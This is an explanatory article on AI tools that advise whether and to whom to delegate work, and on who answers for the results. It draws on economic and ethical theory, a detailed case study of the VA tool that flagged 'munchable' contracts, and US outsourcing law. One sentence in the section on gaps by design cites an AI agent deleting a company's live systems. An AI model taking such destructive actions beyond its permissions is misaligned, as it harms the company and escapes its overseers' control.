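# AI systems that advise on delegating work, and who answers for the results

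## What it means for an AI to advise on delegating work

A delegation adviser is an AI system that recommends whether to hand work over, to whom, or both. The work may be a company's bookkeeping, a building contract or one step in a computer program, and the recipient may be an outside firm, an employee or another AI system. Some advisers also carry out the handover. Whoever hands the task over is the delegator, and whoever receives it is the delegate. A delegate can pass part of its task to another delegate, and a series of such handovers is a delegation chain.

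AI systems that advise on delegating work differ in how much they decide. The weakest only give an opinion, as when a café owner asks a chatbot whether to keep doing the tax return or pay an accountant, and then makes the decision. Stronger ones produce a ranked list for people to approve. Hiring software, for example, sorts two hundred applicants, and a recruiter telephones the top ten. The tool that flagged contracts for cancellation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs also left the approval to people. The strongest assign the work themselves. A ride-hailing app picks the driver for each trip, and nobody at the company reviews the choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how such systems allocate and sequence tasks, set performance measures and enforce norms of behaviour, all of which used to be a manager's job.

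Engineers have divided the same range into more levels. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Three degrees are probably enough for questions of blame, since what matters most is whether a person had a real chance to say no. The boundaries between them are still unclear. For example, a recruiter who reads only the first ten names on a list of 200 has let the software decide about the other 190.

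Any failure that follows such advice involves four roles: the adviser, the decision-maker, whoever did the work, and whoever was harmed. An AI system can be the adviser, but nobody can fine or dismiss software, so the company that built or sold it counts as an adviser too. One party may hold two roles. The ride-hailing company runs the adviser and is also the decision-maker, because it lets the adviser assign trips.

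In a hypothetical office of sixty people, the manager asks an AI system whether to keep payroll in-house or contract it out. The system recommends contracting out and names a provider, and the manager signs. In the second month, the provider leaves the night-shift supplement out of nine employees' pay, and one of them misses a rent payment. The manager says the recommendation contained no warning about supplements. The company that sells the AI system says the manager made the decision and never mentioned a night shift. The provider says the contract lists only base pay and overtime. All of these statements are true, but the nine employees still don't know who is responsible for the error.

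### Why organisations hand work over

The office faced what economists call a make-or-buy decision, the choice between doing work in-house and paying an outside supplier to do it. The standard account begins with *The Nature of the Firm*, in which Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. His answer was that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Long contracts save on negotiation, but the longer the term, the less the buyer can specify in advance, and the buyer may care how the job is done when the supplier does not. A firm avoids some of these costs by directing its own staff, but its managers use resources less well as they have more to organise. Coase therefore expected a firm to grow until organising one more transaction internally cost as much as carrying it out on the market.

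Economists now use the term "transaction cost" for the expense of arranging and policing an exchange, as opposed to producing the thing exchanged. Coase remarked in passing that specialists who sell information about prices could reduce the cost of finding them without eliminating it. A delegation adviser looks like a recent example of such a specialist. It makes the search cheap but, by itself, does much less to reduce the cost of the contract and the checking that follow.

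*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), a Nobel lecture in economics, examines which work a firm should do in-house and which it should buy on the market. Generic work, which needs nothing built specially for one customer, suits the market. In-house work gains the advantage as the work relies more on investments that would lose their value with anyone else, because buyer and supplier then depend on each other and a disruption can turn them into opponents. Some of that dependence develops only after the contract is signed. Ten firms may bid, but once the winner has learned the customer's peculiarities, the customer in effect has only one supplier. Williamson also held that all complex contracts are incomplete, since the people who write them cannot foresee everything. By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory, and Williamson reports that they broadly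 support it.

An AI system could sensibly recommend outsourcing payroll because it looks generic, but an adviser that knew the payroll market well and this particular office poorly would be likely to miss the night-shift supplement, which wasn't generic. Outsourcing also changed how disputes are settled. Williamson noted that a common boss can settle disputes within a firm, while the last resort between firms is a court. The manager gave up the power to tell a payroll clerk to fix the error by Friday in exchange for the right to enforce a contract that does not mention supplements.

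Even with a well-drafted contract, it is difficult to get a supplier to act as the buyer would wish. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some authority to decide. This use of "agent" is older than the software sense and separate from it. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The paper defines the resulting costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (guarantees of good conduct or of compensation), and the residual loss, which is the harm that occurs despite both. For an office that outsources its payroll, these would be a monthly check on a sample of payslips, the provider's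 promise to make good its errors, and the errors that nobody catches. Checking every payslip twice would probably cost more than it saved, so a sensible delegator accepts in advance that there will be some failures, and the question of who answers for them arises from the start.

Tomašev and colleagues expect routine tasks to become easier to monitor when the delegate is an AI, but for high-stakes tasks, they say the cost of rigorous checking may make a human delegate cheaper. They also distinguish delegating a task from merely splitting it into parts, because delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the work.

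### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Responsibility for Failures of Government*, by the political theorist Thompson (2014), uses "responsibility" to mean having contributed to an outcome. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome or face sanctions. People who helped cause a harm may never have to explain themselves, while others may have to even though they did little to cause it.

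The fullest definition of accountability comes from Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, because it does not ensure that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed. An AI system that prints its reasons next to its recommendation is therefore transparent at best, and accountability would require a person or company to defend those reasons to someone with the power to act on the answer.

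Liability is narrower, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Suppose the law requires the employer in the payroll example to pay the missing wages, no matter who caused the error. The employer is then liable, and the nine employees get their money. The seller of the AI system shares responsibility because it contributed to the choice of provider, but the employees have no forum in which to ask the seller why its system recommended that provider.

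An accountability gap is a harm that nobody can be made to explain or compensate for, or a harm that someone must answer for despite having had no real control over it. A gap can exist even when people have resigned and paid compensation, if they had no real control over the harm.

### How accountability goes missing

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, at least in politics, and the gesture tends to end the search for anyone else responsible, as Thompson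 later observed. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused.

The alternative is to hold individuals responsible. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People can therefore excuse themselves by saying that they didn't cause the outcome, couldn't have known or had no choice. Many such excuses fail once someone describes the harm precisely enough. For example, nobody in particular caused "the payroll failure", but somebody drew up a list of pay elements and left one off. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for a common type of fault that any competent official should anticipate. The method has limits. Thompson concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the combined wrongdoing of the individuals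 involved.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias sets out a different difficulty, which learning machines pose. Matthias argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer does if it does not. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules after the sale, so no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer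 could not have predicted this, and nobody operating the lift did anything wrong. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no one has enough control over a machine's action to assume responsibility for it. Better engineering would not close the gap entirely, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

How far this applies to delegation advisers depends on how they work. Software that keeps revising its rankings based on past assignments closely resembles the lift. A chatbot whose developer fixed its parameters before release resembles it less, though it shares another feature that Matthias ascribed to neural networks: testers can try inputs and watch the outputs, but they cannot look up what the network has learned and what it has missed.

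Both accounts end with nobody to blame, but Elish noticed that after real accidents somebody often is blamed, and it tends to be the person nearest the controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and control passed to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. They misread the situation, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Some mentioned further down that Airbus knew of an icing problem with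 the sensors on this model and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish connects the pattern to a decades-old US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

Elish says the concept describes who fills a gap, not why the gap arose, and concerns public blame more than legal liability. Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the machine and its manufacturer. The news broke nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. Crumple zones seem more likely when the publicity comes before investigators trace the fault. A handful of accidents cannot show how common they are, but the recruiter with two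 hundred ranked names and one free afternoon is in a recognisable position, as the person who formally gave approval but had little time or information to do otherwise.

### Gaps by design, and what advice adds

One reply is that the people who set up an arrangement often choose to leave these gaps in responsibility. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to the word "autonomous" because it draws attention away from those people. When an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, someone defined its permissions, someone designed its training and someone authorised its use. Matthias partly concedes the point, noting in footnotes that the manufacturer of the lift might still answer for selling it without proper warning, and that a society may knowingly accept a risky technology for its benefits. Thompson proposed appointing named people, after one failure and before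 the next, to monitor an organisation's structure and get its defects corrected. If they neglect that, everyone knows whom to blame. For the office, this could be as simple as assigning one person to compare the provider's first payslips with the old ones.

The reply works best where a single party made the arrangement, as the office manager did. Otherwise the original problem returns. Organisations take shape through many decisions over many years, and Thompson points out that the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. Medsker and Virmani themselves attribute the vacuum partly to the fact that no single actor controls every link and that these systems act faster than people can intervene. Some gaps also follow from the tool's purpose. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced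 pathologist is available. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would close the gap but remove the reason for having the program.

Ordinary delegation involves a delegator and a delegate, linked by an order or a contract. A delegation adviser is another party, one that shapes the decision without making it. Human advisers in that position have often escaped blame, though not always. In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2004) recalls that the ministers of Chinese emperors could reportedly expect to be pickled in brine when decisions went wrong. Today people commonly assume that an official's advisers bear no responsibility for what the official does with honest advice. Thompson examines three grounds for excusing them, which concern causation, intention and role, and rejects each as a sufficient test but allows that each may contribute to a full account.

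Thompson was writing about one kind of government adviser and doubted that a general theory would come easily, so the extension to software is tentative. But the seller of the payroll system could make all three pleas. The manager's own choice came between the recommendation and the harm; nobody at the company meant anyone to go unpaid; and its product only informs, leaving customers to decide. The first and third of these lose force as the adviser gains power. A manager who reads an opinion can ask elsewhere. By the time a ranked list arrives, the software has already pushed most of the alternatives out of sight, and when the system assigns the work itself the only human decision left to point to is the decision to switch it on. (Whether the law sees it this way is at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software.)

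An AI's advice also gives the person who decides new excuses. A manager who picks a provider unaided has to defend the choice. A manager who followed a recommendation can plead ignorance because the system seemed to know more, and one whose employer expects staff to follow the software can say they had little choice.

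## The Veterans Affairs tool that flagged contracts to cancel

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for military veterans, and it pays outside firms for much of the work needed to run them. In March 2025 an engineer there used a language model to sort the department's contracts into those worth keeping and those it could cancel. An organisation usually faces the make-or-buy question before it signs a contract, but the engineer used the tool to reconsider it for work that contractors were already doing. About a third of the tool's recommendations were based on the claim that VA employees could do the work instead.

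Most of the public evidence comes from ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit newsroom. Its reporters obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, showed both to half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement, and interviewed the engineer. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), an account of the reporting from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes AI's role in choosing contracts as undisclosed. But the engineer had put a version of his code online in late March 2025, and in May he wrote in a blog post that he had used a language model to flag contracts, as Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reported.

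### From the order to the list

In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave government agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, was already pressing the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to cancel contracts. The VA said it had 76,000 contracts, so reading them all in 30 days would have meant reading more than 2,500 a day.

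Sahil Lavingia joined DOGE's team at the VA on 17 March. He had founded a small e-commerce company and had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer, but none in government or health care and no formal training in AI. He finished the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could have done the review by hand in the time allowed, and that even with code "it's not really possible". The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", his word for those the department could cancel. He gave VA employees a list of the contracts with the munchable ones at the top, and left the decisions to them.

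The department was cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* reported that it announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before he started, so those cannot have resulted from the tool. The tool also cannot have been the source of a rule that employees had to justify keeping a contract in 255 characters or fewer, because ProPublica found that rule in an internal email that predates Lavingia's analysis.

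### How the tool sorted contracts

The tool sent each contract's text to an OpenAI model with written instructions, called a prompt. Long portions of the prompt are in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's annotated version.

Lavingia gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, "to stay within token limits", as he noted in the code. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes.) Those characters covered the first few pages, which in these contracts held only sparse summary information. OpenAI had models that accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had a contract for.

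In the first pass, the model had to extract ten facts, including the contract number, the supplier, a description of the work and the total value, and to write "Not found" for anything missing. It wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked up an unrelated number from the page. Public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

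The second pass used the same opening pages to decide whether the contract was munchable. The main rules were these:

| Rule in the prompt | Label | What the model had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Direct patient care (e.g., bedside nurse)" | Not munchable | Which supporting work counts as care |
| "Necessary consultants that can't be insourced" | Not munchable | Which consultants are necessary |
| "Multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Munchable | What a layer is |
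| "Services that could easily be replaced by in-house W2 employees" | Munchable | Whether the VA had anyone to do the work |

W2 employees are ordinary payroll staff, named after the US tax form they receive. The last two rules mattered most. For example, the model labeled internet service for VA offices munchable on the grounds that it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably provide it.

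Elsewhere the prompt contradicted itself. Lavingia put "healthcare technology management" among the "soft services" to cut, but also told the model to spare the "maintenance of critical medical equipment", which is a large part of what healthcare technology managers do. He listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection as exceptions, and the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts anyway. In one case it described the services as essential to accurate medical records and billing, then classified them as a soft service and flagged the contract.

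Lavingia did not define work that VA staff could "easily" take over, but he supplied ten examples, including video production, call centres, PowerPoint presentations, basic IT support and event planning. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. US law reserves some work (inherently governmental functions) for government employees, but Lavingia considered only whether staff could do the job easily, and did not compare costs. Many firms sell these services in much the same form, and on Williamson's account an organisation should normally buy such generic work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how governments use AI, told ProPublica that these services are cheaper to contract for and that taking them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

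The VA also had few spare staff to take on the work. It had a hiring freeze, and officials aimed to cut around 80,000 jobs from a workforce of nearly 500,000. Lavingia acknowledged that some of the listed work might be better left to contractors, and said he did not want to cancel contracts if the VA would then have to hire. He had come to a similar view about software. The blog post *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes him recalling that he had hoped to bring the VA's programming in-house before "realizing why so much of it was outsourced", partly because security rules stopped him from installing basic tools on his government laptop.

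The single label "munchable" also didn't distinguish work that nobody needed from necessary work that employees could do. The VA can stop paying for unneeded work and do nothing more, but if the work is necessary, somebody has to take it over before the contractor leaves.

At least one person besides Lavingia shaped the prompt. A passage headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors" adds three instructions, numbered 2 to 4, and each makes the model flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". He guessed that the missing number 1 was a suggestion he had disagreed with. ProPublica found no clarification that dealt with a contract the tool had wrongly flagged. Corrections of this kind should make a tool miss fewer contracts that deserve cancelling, but also flag more that do not.

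### The ceiling-lift contract

For one contract, the first pass returned "not found" in every field, including the supplier, the value and the description of the work. The model still labelled the contract munchable. Its explanation began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", followed by an assumption that the contract was for administrative or related services.

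The contract was in fact for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, three of them in Maryland. Employees use the lifts to reposition patients, and according to the contract they are "critical safety devices for employees and patients". Lavingia had told the model to spare maintenance of critical medical equipment, so the tool would probably have spared this contract if the model had received that sentence.

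The model could not go and look for a missing contract, as a clerk who opened an empty file would. It could answer only "munchable" or "not munchable", with "N/A" reserved for amendments to existing contracts, so no label fit an empty file. The rules also made an empty file more likely to be flagged, because contracts were kept off the list if they showed a connection to patient care, and an empty file showed none. Adding a label for contracts that a person needed to read would have avoided this particular error.

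ProPublica reported that the tool flagged the contract, but did not report that the VA cancelled it. The damage from a flag like this depends on what the next person sees. A reviewer who saw only the word "munchable" and a fluent one-sentence explanation would have had little reason to suspect that the model had no information about the contract, but seeing ten blank fields as well would have made that obvious.

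### Who decided

Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review" and that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He compared doing that to an episode of *The Office* in which a character drives into a lake while following a map's directions.

The department agreed that people had made the decisions. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that they came from "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", including the specialists responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. He said the VA would not cancel contracts that served veterans, or that covered work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. He also called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

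This defence has some support. The VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, later counted 435 contracts that the VA had terminated for convenience, meaning that the government judged ending them to be in its own interest. Even if all 435 had been on Lavingia's list, the VA would have terminated fewer than a quarter of the contracts he flagged, so it evidently did not just follow the list, though it may have let some of the other contracts lapse or reduced their scope.

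It is also unclear how much the list affected which contracts were cancelled. By June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed the cancellation of at least two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts, or a little over 1 per cent. They included one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments and another for blood analysis in a VA research project. VA officials had by then reported ending nearly 600 of the department's 76,000 contracts, a little under 1 per cent. ProPublica counted only the cancellations it could confirm, so the real number of flagged contracts cancelled was probably higher, but these figures alone do not show that flagging a contract made its cancellation much more likely.

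The defence is weaker on who the reviewers were and how much time they had. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not tell who made the final decision on a given contract. That is a serious problem for accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum can't question decision-makers without knowing who they are. The department had said in March that its specialists could stop a cancellation they thought harmful. But lawmakers wrote in a letter to the VA secretary, Doug Collins, that he had himself admitted that the department at first disregarded the specialists' feedback. The Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee published the letter.

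The inspector general's findings on the early reviews are worse for the department. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a post on a sardonic blog about government, describes them in detail. On 21 February 2025 officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions (a contract can include several separate orders) and had less than 11 hours to review them all, get senior approval and report back. Some offices did not finish. The director of one office told the inspector general that VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. The VA had a sensible questionnaire for these reviews, which asked, for instance, whether a contract required skills the department could not hire, but the deadlines left little time to use it.

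All this shows that "multilevel review" at the VA could mean several levels of people with almost no time, but it happened almost a month before Lavingia wrote his tool, so it does not show how reviewers treated his list. The pressure continued, with senior officials issuing at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. Even a reviewer with enough time may lean towards a recommendation, a tendency studied in experiments on advice.

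Lavingia wrote that DOGE had no direct authority and that the agency heads who made the real decisions were "wise to let DOGE act as the 'fall guy'", a remark quoted in the Tech Brief podcast episode *Inside the DOGE*. He had an obvious interest in saying so. If he was right, this was the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a machine. Here the group that supplied the machine could absorb the blame for senior officials' decisions.

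Lavingia lost his access to VA systems on 9 May 2025, after 55 days. He had talked to the magazine *Fast Company* about his work. In an interview carried by The Public's Radio, *Former DOGE engineer on his experience working for the cost cutting unit*, he attributed his dismissal to his openness, though he said nobody had told him so directly. A VA spokesperson declined to comment. ProPublica published the tool's errors four weeks after the dismissal.

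### What the inspector general found

On 13 June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate, in a letter that the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) published. Besides the number of cancellations, they wanted to know what instructions Lavingia had received, whether anyone had approved his code, how much the department's own specialists had taken part, and whether the VA had arranged replacements before ending the contracts.

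It took until September 2026 to get a reliable count. The senators' letter, a report by ProPublica and the Bureaucracy Times post between them give six different totals:

| Date | Who counted, and what | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Leaked VA list of contracts to cancel | More than 870 |
| March 2025 | VA announcement of cancellations | 585 |
| May 2025 | VA list for Congress of contracts "terminated and closed" | More than 445 |
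| June 2025 | Democratic members of the Senate committee, from their own review | 655 |
| July 2025 | VA list for Congress of contracts terminated or in the process | 1,667 |
| September 2026 | Inspector general, contracts terminated for convenience | 435 |

The VA's spokesman explained the short list in May by saying in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that winding down a contract can take months, so completed terminations lag behind decisions. The long list in July is harder to excuse, because the inspector general found that the VA had terminated only 366 of the 1,667 contracts on it and had later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the rest were orders that had ended normally, including some for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps. According to one VA official, DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

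The department's dollar total was less accurate than its contract count. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) notes that the department first reported $120.9 billion in cancelled contracts. The inspector general put the figure at $1.1 billion. One contract action that the VA listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times traces these errors to a dashboard that miscalculated values and to officials who did not know contracting terms. The language model wrongly valued contracts at $34 million, but the department made errors on a similar scale without it.

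The inspector general was less critical of the VA's procedure. Heckman (2026) reported in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the reviews were rushed, but the VA generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. Those rules govern how an agency ends a contract and settles with the supplier, so an agency can follow them and still end the wrong contract.

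The inspector general made no recommendations. The VA's procurement leadership, which had already sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, accepted the report without comment. Bureaucracy Times attributes the trouble to deadlines, duplicated lists and inexperienced officials, and does not mention Lavingia's tool. Congress therefore learned more about how many contracts the VA had ended than about why it had chosen them.

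The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has published related reviews. One (GAO, 2026) examined how DOGE calculated the savings it claimed across the government. Another found that the VA cut its contracting staff by about 15 per cent between April and November 2025. The department said contracting staff were among the people checking each cancellation.

Contractors could pursue their own claims. The law firm PilieroMazza urged those affected to learn their rights, and told them that the VA had acted partly on the recommendations of a hastily built AI tool. By the time of the inspector general's report, 267 of the terminated contracts had reached a settlement. The government paid nothing in 150 of them, and the other 117 cost it about $10.6 million, an average of roughly $90,000 each. The government can terminate a contract for convenience without showing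 that the supplier did anything wrong, so proof that a model misread the contract would probably add little to a supplier's claim.

### Effects on veterans' care

The evidence of harm to veterans consists mostly of warnings and testimony. Hospital staff warned in internal emails about cancelled contracts for cancer registries, which collect and analyse information on patients' treatment. ProPublica reported that DOGE had marked one such contract "for immediate termination". At a lawmakers' forum in June 2025, Benjamin Ambrose said he had worked under a cancelled contract to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said that nobody left at the department did that work and that those veterans were "being locked out forever".

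The senators' staff reviewed more than 650 terminations and judged that most appeared to involve services for veterans or critical operations. They listed four contracts for cancer and tumour registries and more than 110 for construction and infrastructure, including boiler maintenance. Database descriptions of the contracts don't show whether anyone took over the work or whether any patients went without care.

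Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reported that VA officials maintained the terminations had "no negative impact". The officials had a stake in that claim because they were judging their own department's decisions, as did Ambrose in describing the loss of his own work. The department told Congress in April 2025 that it would move $343 million from cancelled contracts to community care, under which the VA pays outside providers to treat veterans. Some veterans may have gained from that, and a fair account of the effects would include them.

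Anyone trying to link a particular harm to Lavingia's tool would need to know which flagged contracts the VA ended, who approved each termination and what information that person had. The VA did not build a database to track the changes until April 2025, at least two weeks after Lavingia wrote the first version of the tool.

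## Legal limits on outsourcing in US government and EU finance

US law bars the government from outsourcing certain work, and procurement rules list terminating a contract among the acts a contractor may not perform. The VA's language model could therefore flag contracts, but an official had to end them. European Union financial law instead lets a bank outsource most of its computing but holds the bank fully responsible for the result. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules with human and corporate delegates in mind, and neither deals directly with software that advises on delegating work.

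### Work that only US officials may do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Agencies* (2026), these functions include carrying out the law in ways that significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons.

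The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, bans agencies from contracting out work that meets the definition. The current text, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, gives 20 examples, among them commanding troops, hiring federal employees and deciding budget policy. Under the most relevant entry here, on purchasing, only officials may decide what the government buys, award a contract, judge whether its costs are reasonable, or terminate it. An agency can let a contractor buy supplies within set price ranges, but it can't hire a firm to decide which of the agency's contracts should end.

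The wording is new and not yet part of the codified regulation. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to cut the FAR to what statutes or sound purchasing require. The council that writes the FAR then published simplified model text. Virtually all agencies have adopted it through "class deviations", standing permissions to depart from the codified regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* took effect on 1 February 2026. In June 2026 the council began turning the model text into permanent regulation and proposed moving the ban from Part 7, on planning, to Part 37, on service contracts. It then issued a second round of proposed rules covering other parts.

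The rewrite changed little in the ban itself. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows that "shall not" became "must not" and that all 20 examples remain, with simpler grammar.

Officials describe a second category of work as "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. The FAR's examples include helping to plan purchases, evaluating another contractor's performance and giving officials legal advice. Contractors may do this work, but it can "cross the line" into the forbidden category depending on how the contractor or the agency handles it. The distinction is sometimes narrow. For example, a contractor may vote on a source evaluation board, which assesses bids, but not on a source selection board, which chooses the winner.

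Policy Letter 11-01 (Office of Federal Procurement Policy, 2011) gives the fullest guidance on the boundary. The office is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that supervises federal management. The letter tells agencies to consider using their own employees for closely associated work, and to watch contractors closely if they use them instead. It also advises agencies to classify individual tasks, because one function often includes several types of work. For example, a contractor may collect information on a supplier and recommend a performance rating, but an official must determine the rating.

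Under a stricter rule, the Department of Defense may contract out purchasing work closely associated with inherently governmental functions only if suitable military or civilian staff cannot reasonably be made available, and only if its own staff oversee the contractor and do the inherently governmental part themselves. The department also requires the contracting officer, who has authority to sign and manage the contract, to make sure the agency deals with any conflict of interest.

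The letter's third category, critical functions, covers work an agency needs in order to control its mission and operations. Contractors may also do this work if the agency keeps enough trained employees to understand it, manage it and cope if the contractor defaults. For instance, an agency might pay a firm to run its benefits computers, but it would need employees who could tell whether the system was calculating benefits correctly. The same reasoning would apply to an AI adviser, because an agency that relied on one for several years to judge its contractors could lose the employees able to tell when the advice was wrong.

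Commenters disagreed about where to draw these lines. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy received more than 30,350 responses to its draft. About 30,000 were copies of a form letter whose senders asked the office to extend the ban to closely associated and critical work. About 240 respondents sent another form letter, warning that the policy would discourage managers from using the private sector. The office kept the statutory definition and relied on oversight for everything outside it.

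### Comparing the cost of employees and contractors

Agencies can choose whether to do work outside the ban themselves or contract it out, and for decades the government had a formal procedure for making that choice. The Eisenhower administration set out the first policy in 1955. OMB's predecessor issued Circular A-76 in 1966, and OMB last revised it in 2003.

Under the circular, an agency announces a competition and writes a description of the work. Private firms bid, and the agency designs the "most efficient organization" its own employees could form to do the same job. Officials compare the costs using a prescribed method and software. A standard competition should finish within 12 months and a streamlined one within 90 days.

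The 2003 circular also gives the incumbent side a margin in standard competitions, to allow for the disruption of switching. To take over work from employees, a contractor has to beat their cost by 10 per cent of the personnel costs in the employees' bid, or by $10 million if that is less. If the employees bid $40 million, including $30 million for personnel, the margin is $3 million and the contractor's cost must be below $37 million.

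Congress stopped these competitions in 2009 by forbidding agencies to spend money on them, and it has renewed the restriction in later spending laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, an independent review found that A-76 had contributed to the problems at Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, between 2001 and 2007.

*PGI 207.302 Policy* (2026), Pentagon guidance in its edition of 7 May, describes the moratorium as ongoing and as barring the conversion to contract of any work that civilian employees currently perform. There is pressure to relax it. An April 2025 Pentagon memo called for privatising functions that are not inherently governmental, and an amendment published by the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 defence bill would repeal several restrictions specific to the military and exempt some services at military bases from A-76.

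The 2025 rewrite removed the A-76 instructions from the FAR without lifting the moratorium. Part 7 still lists "determining whether to use commercial or Government resources" among the subjects it covers, but the subpart that explained how to do this is now blank. The rewrite also removed the clause requiring contracts that replaced federal employees to offer them first refusal of the resulting jobs, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the proposed permanent rule would drop it.

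The moratorium restricts only moving work from employees to contractors, so an AI adviser could recommend bringing work in-house, as the VA's tool often did, without conflicting with it. Advice to outsource is riskier. The 2024 spending law forbids agencies to "begin or announce a study or public-private competition" on converting employees' work under A-76 or any similar policy. Congress presumably had long official studies in mind, and a manager's single question to a chatbot would probably not count. A department that used a tool to screen all its in-house work for outsourcing candidates would come much closer to conducting a banned study.

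Such a tool would also have little recent evidence to learn from. The Congressional Research Service found no studies of public-private competitions from the past five years, and it says the inventories of work that agencies could contract out are dated and sporadic.

### Whether an official's signature is enough

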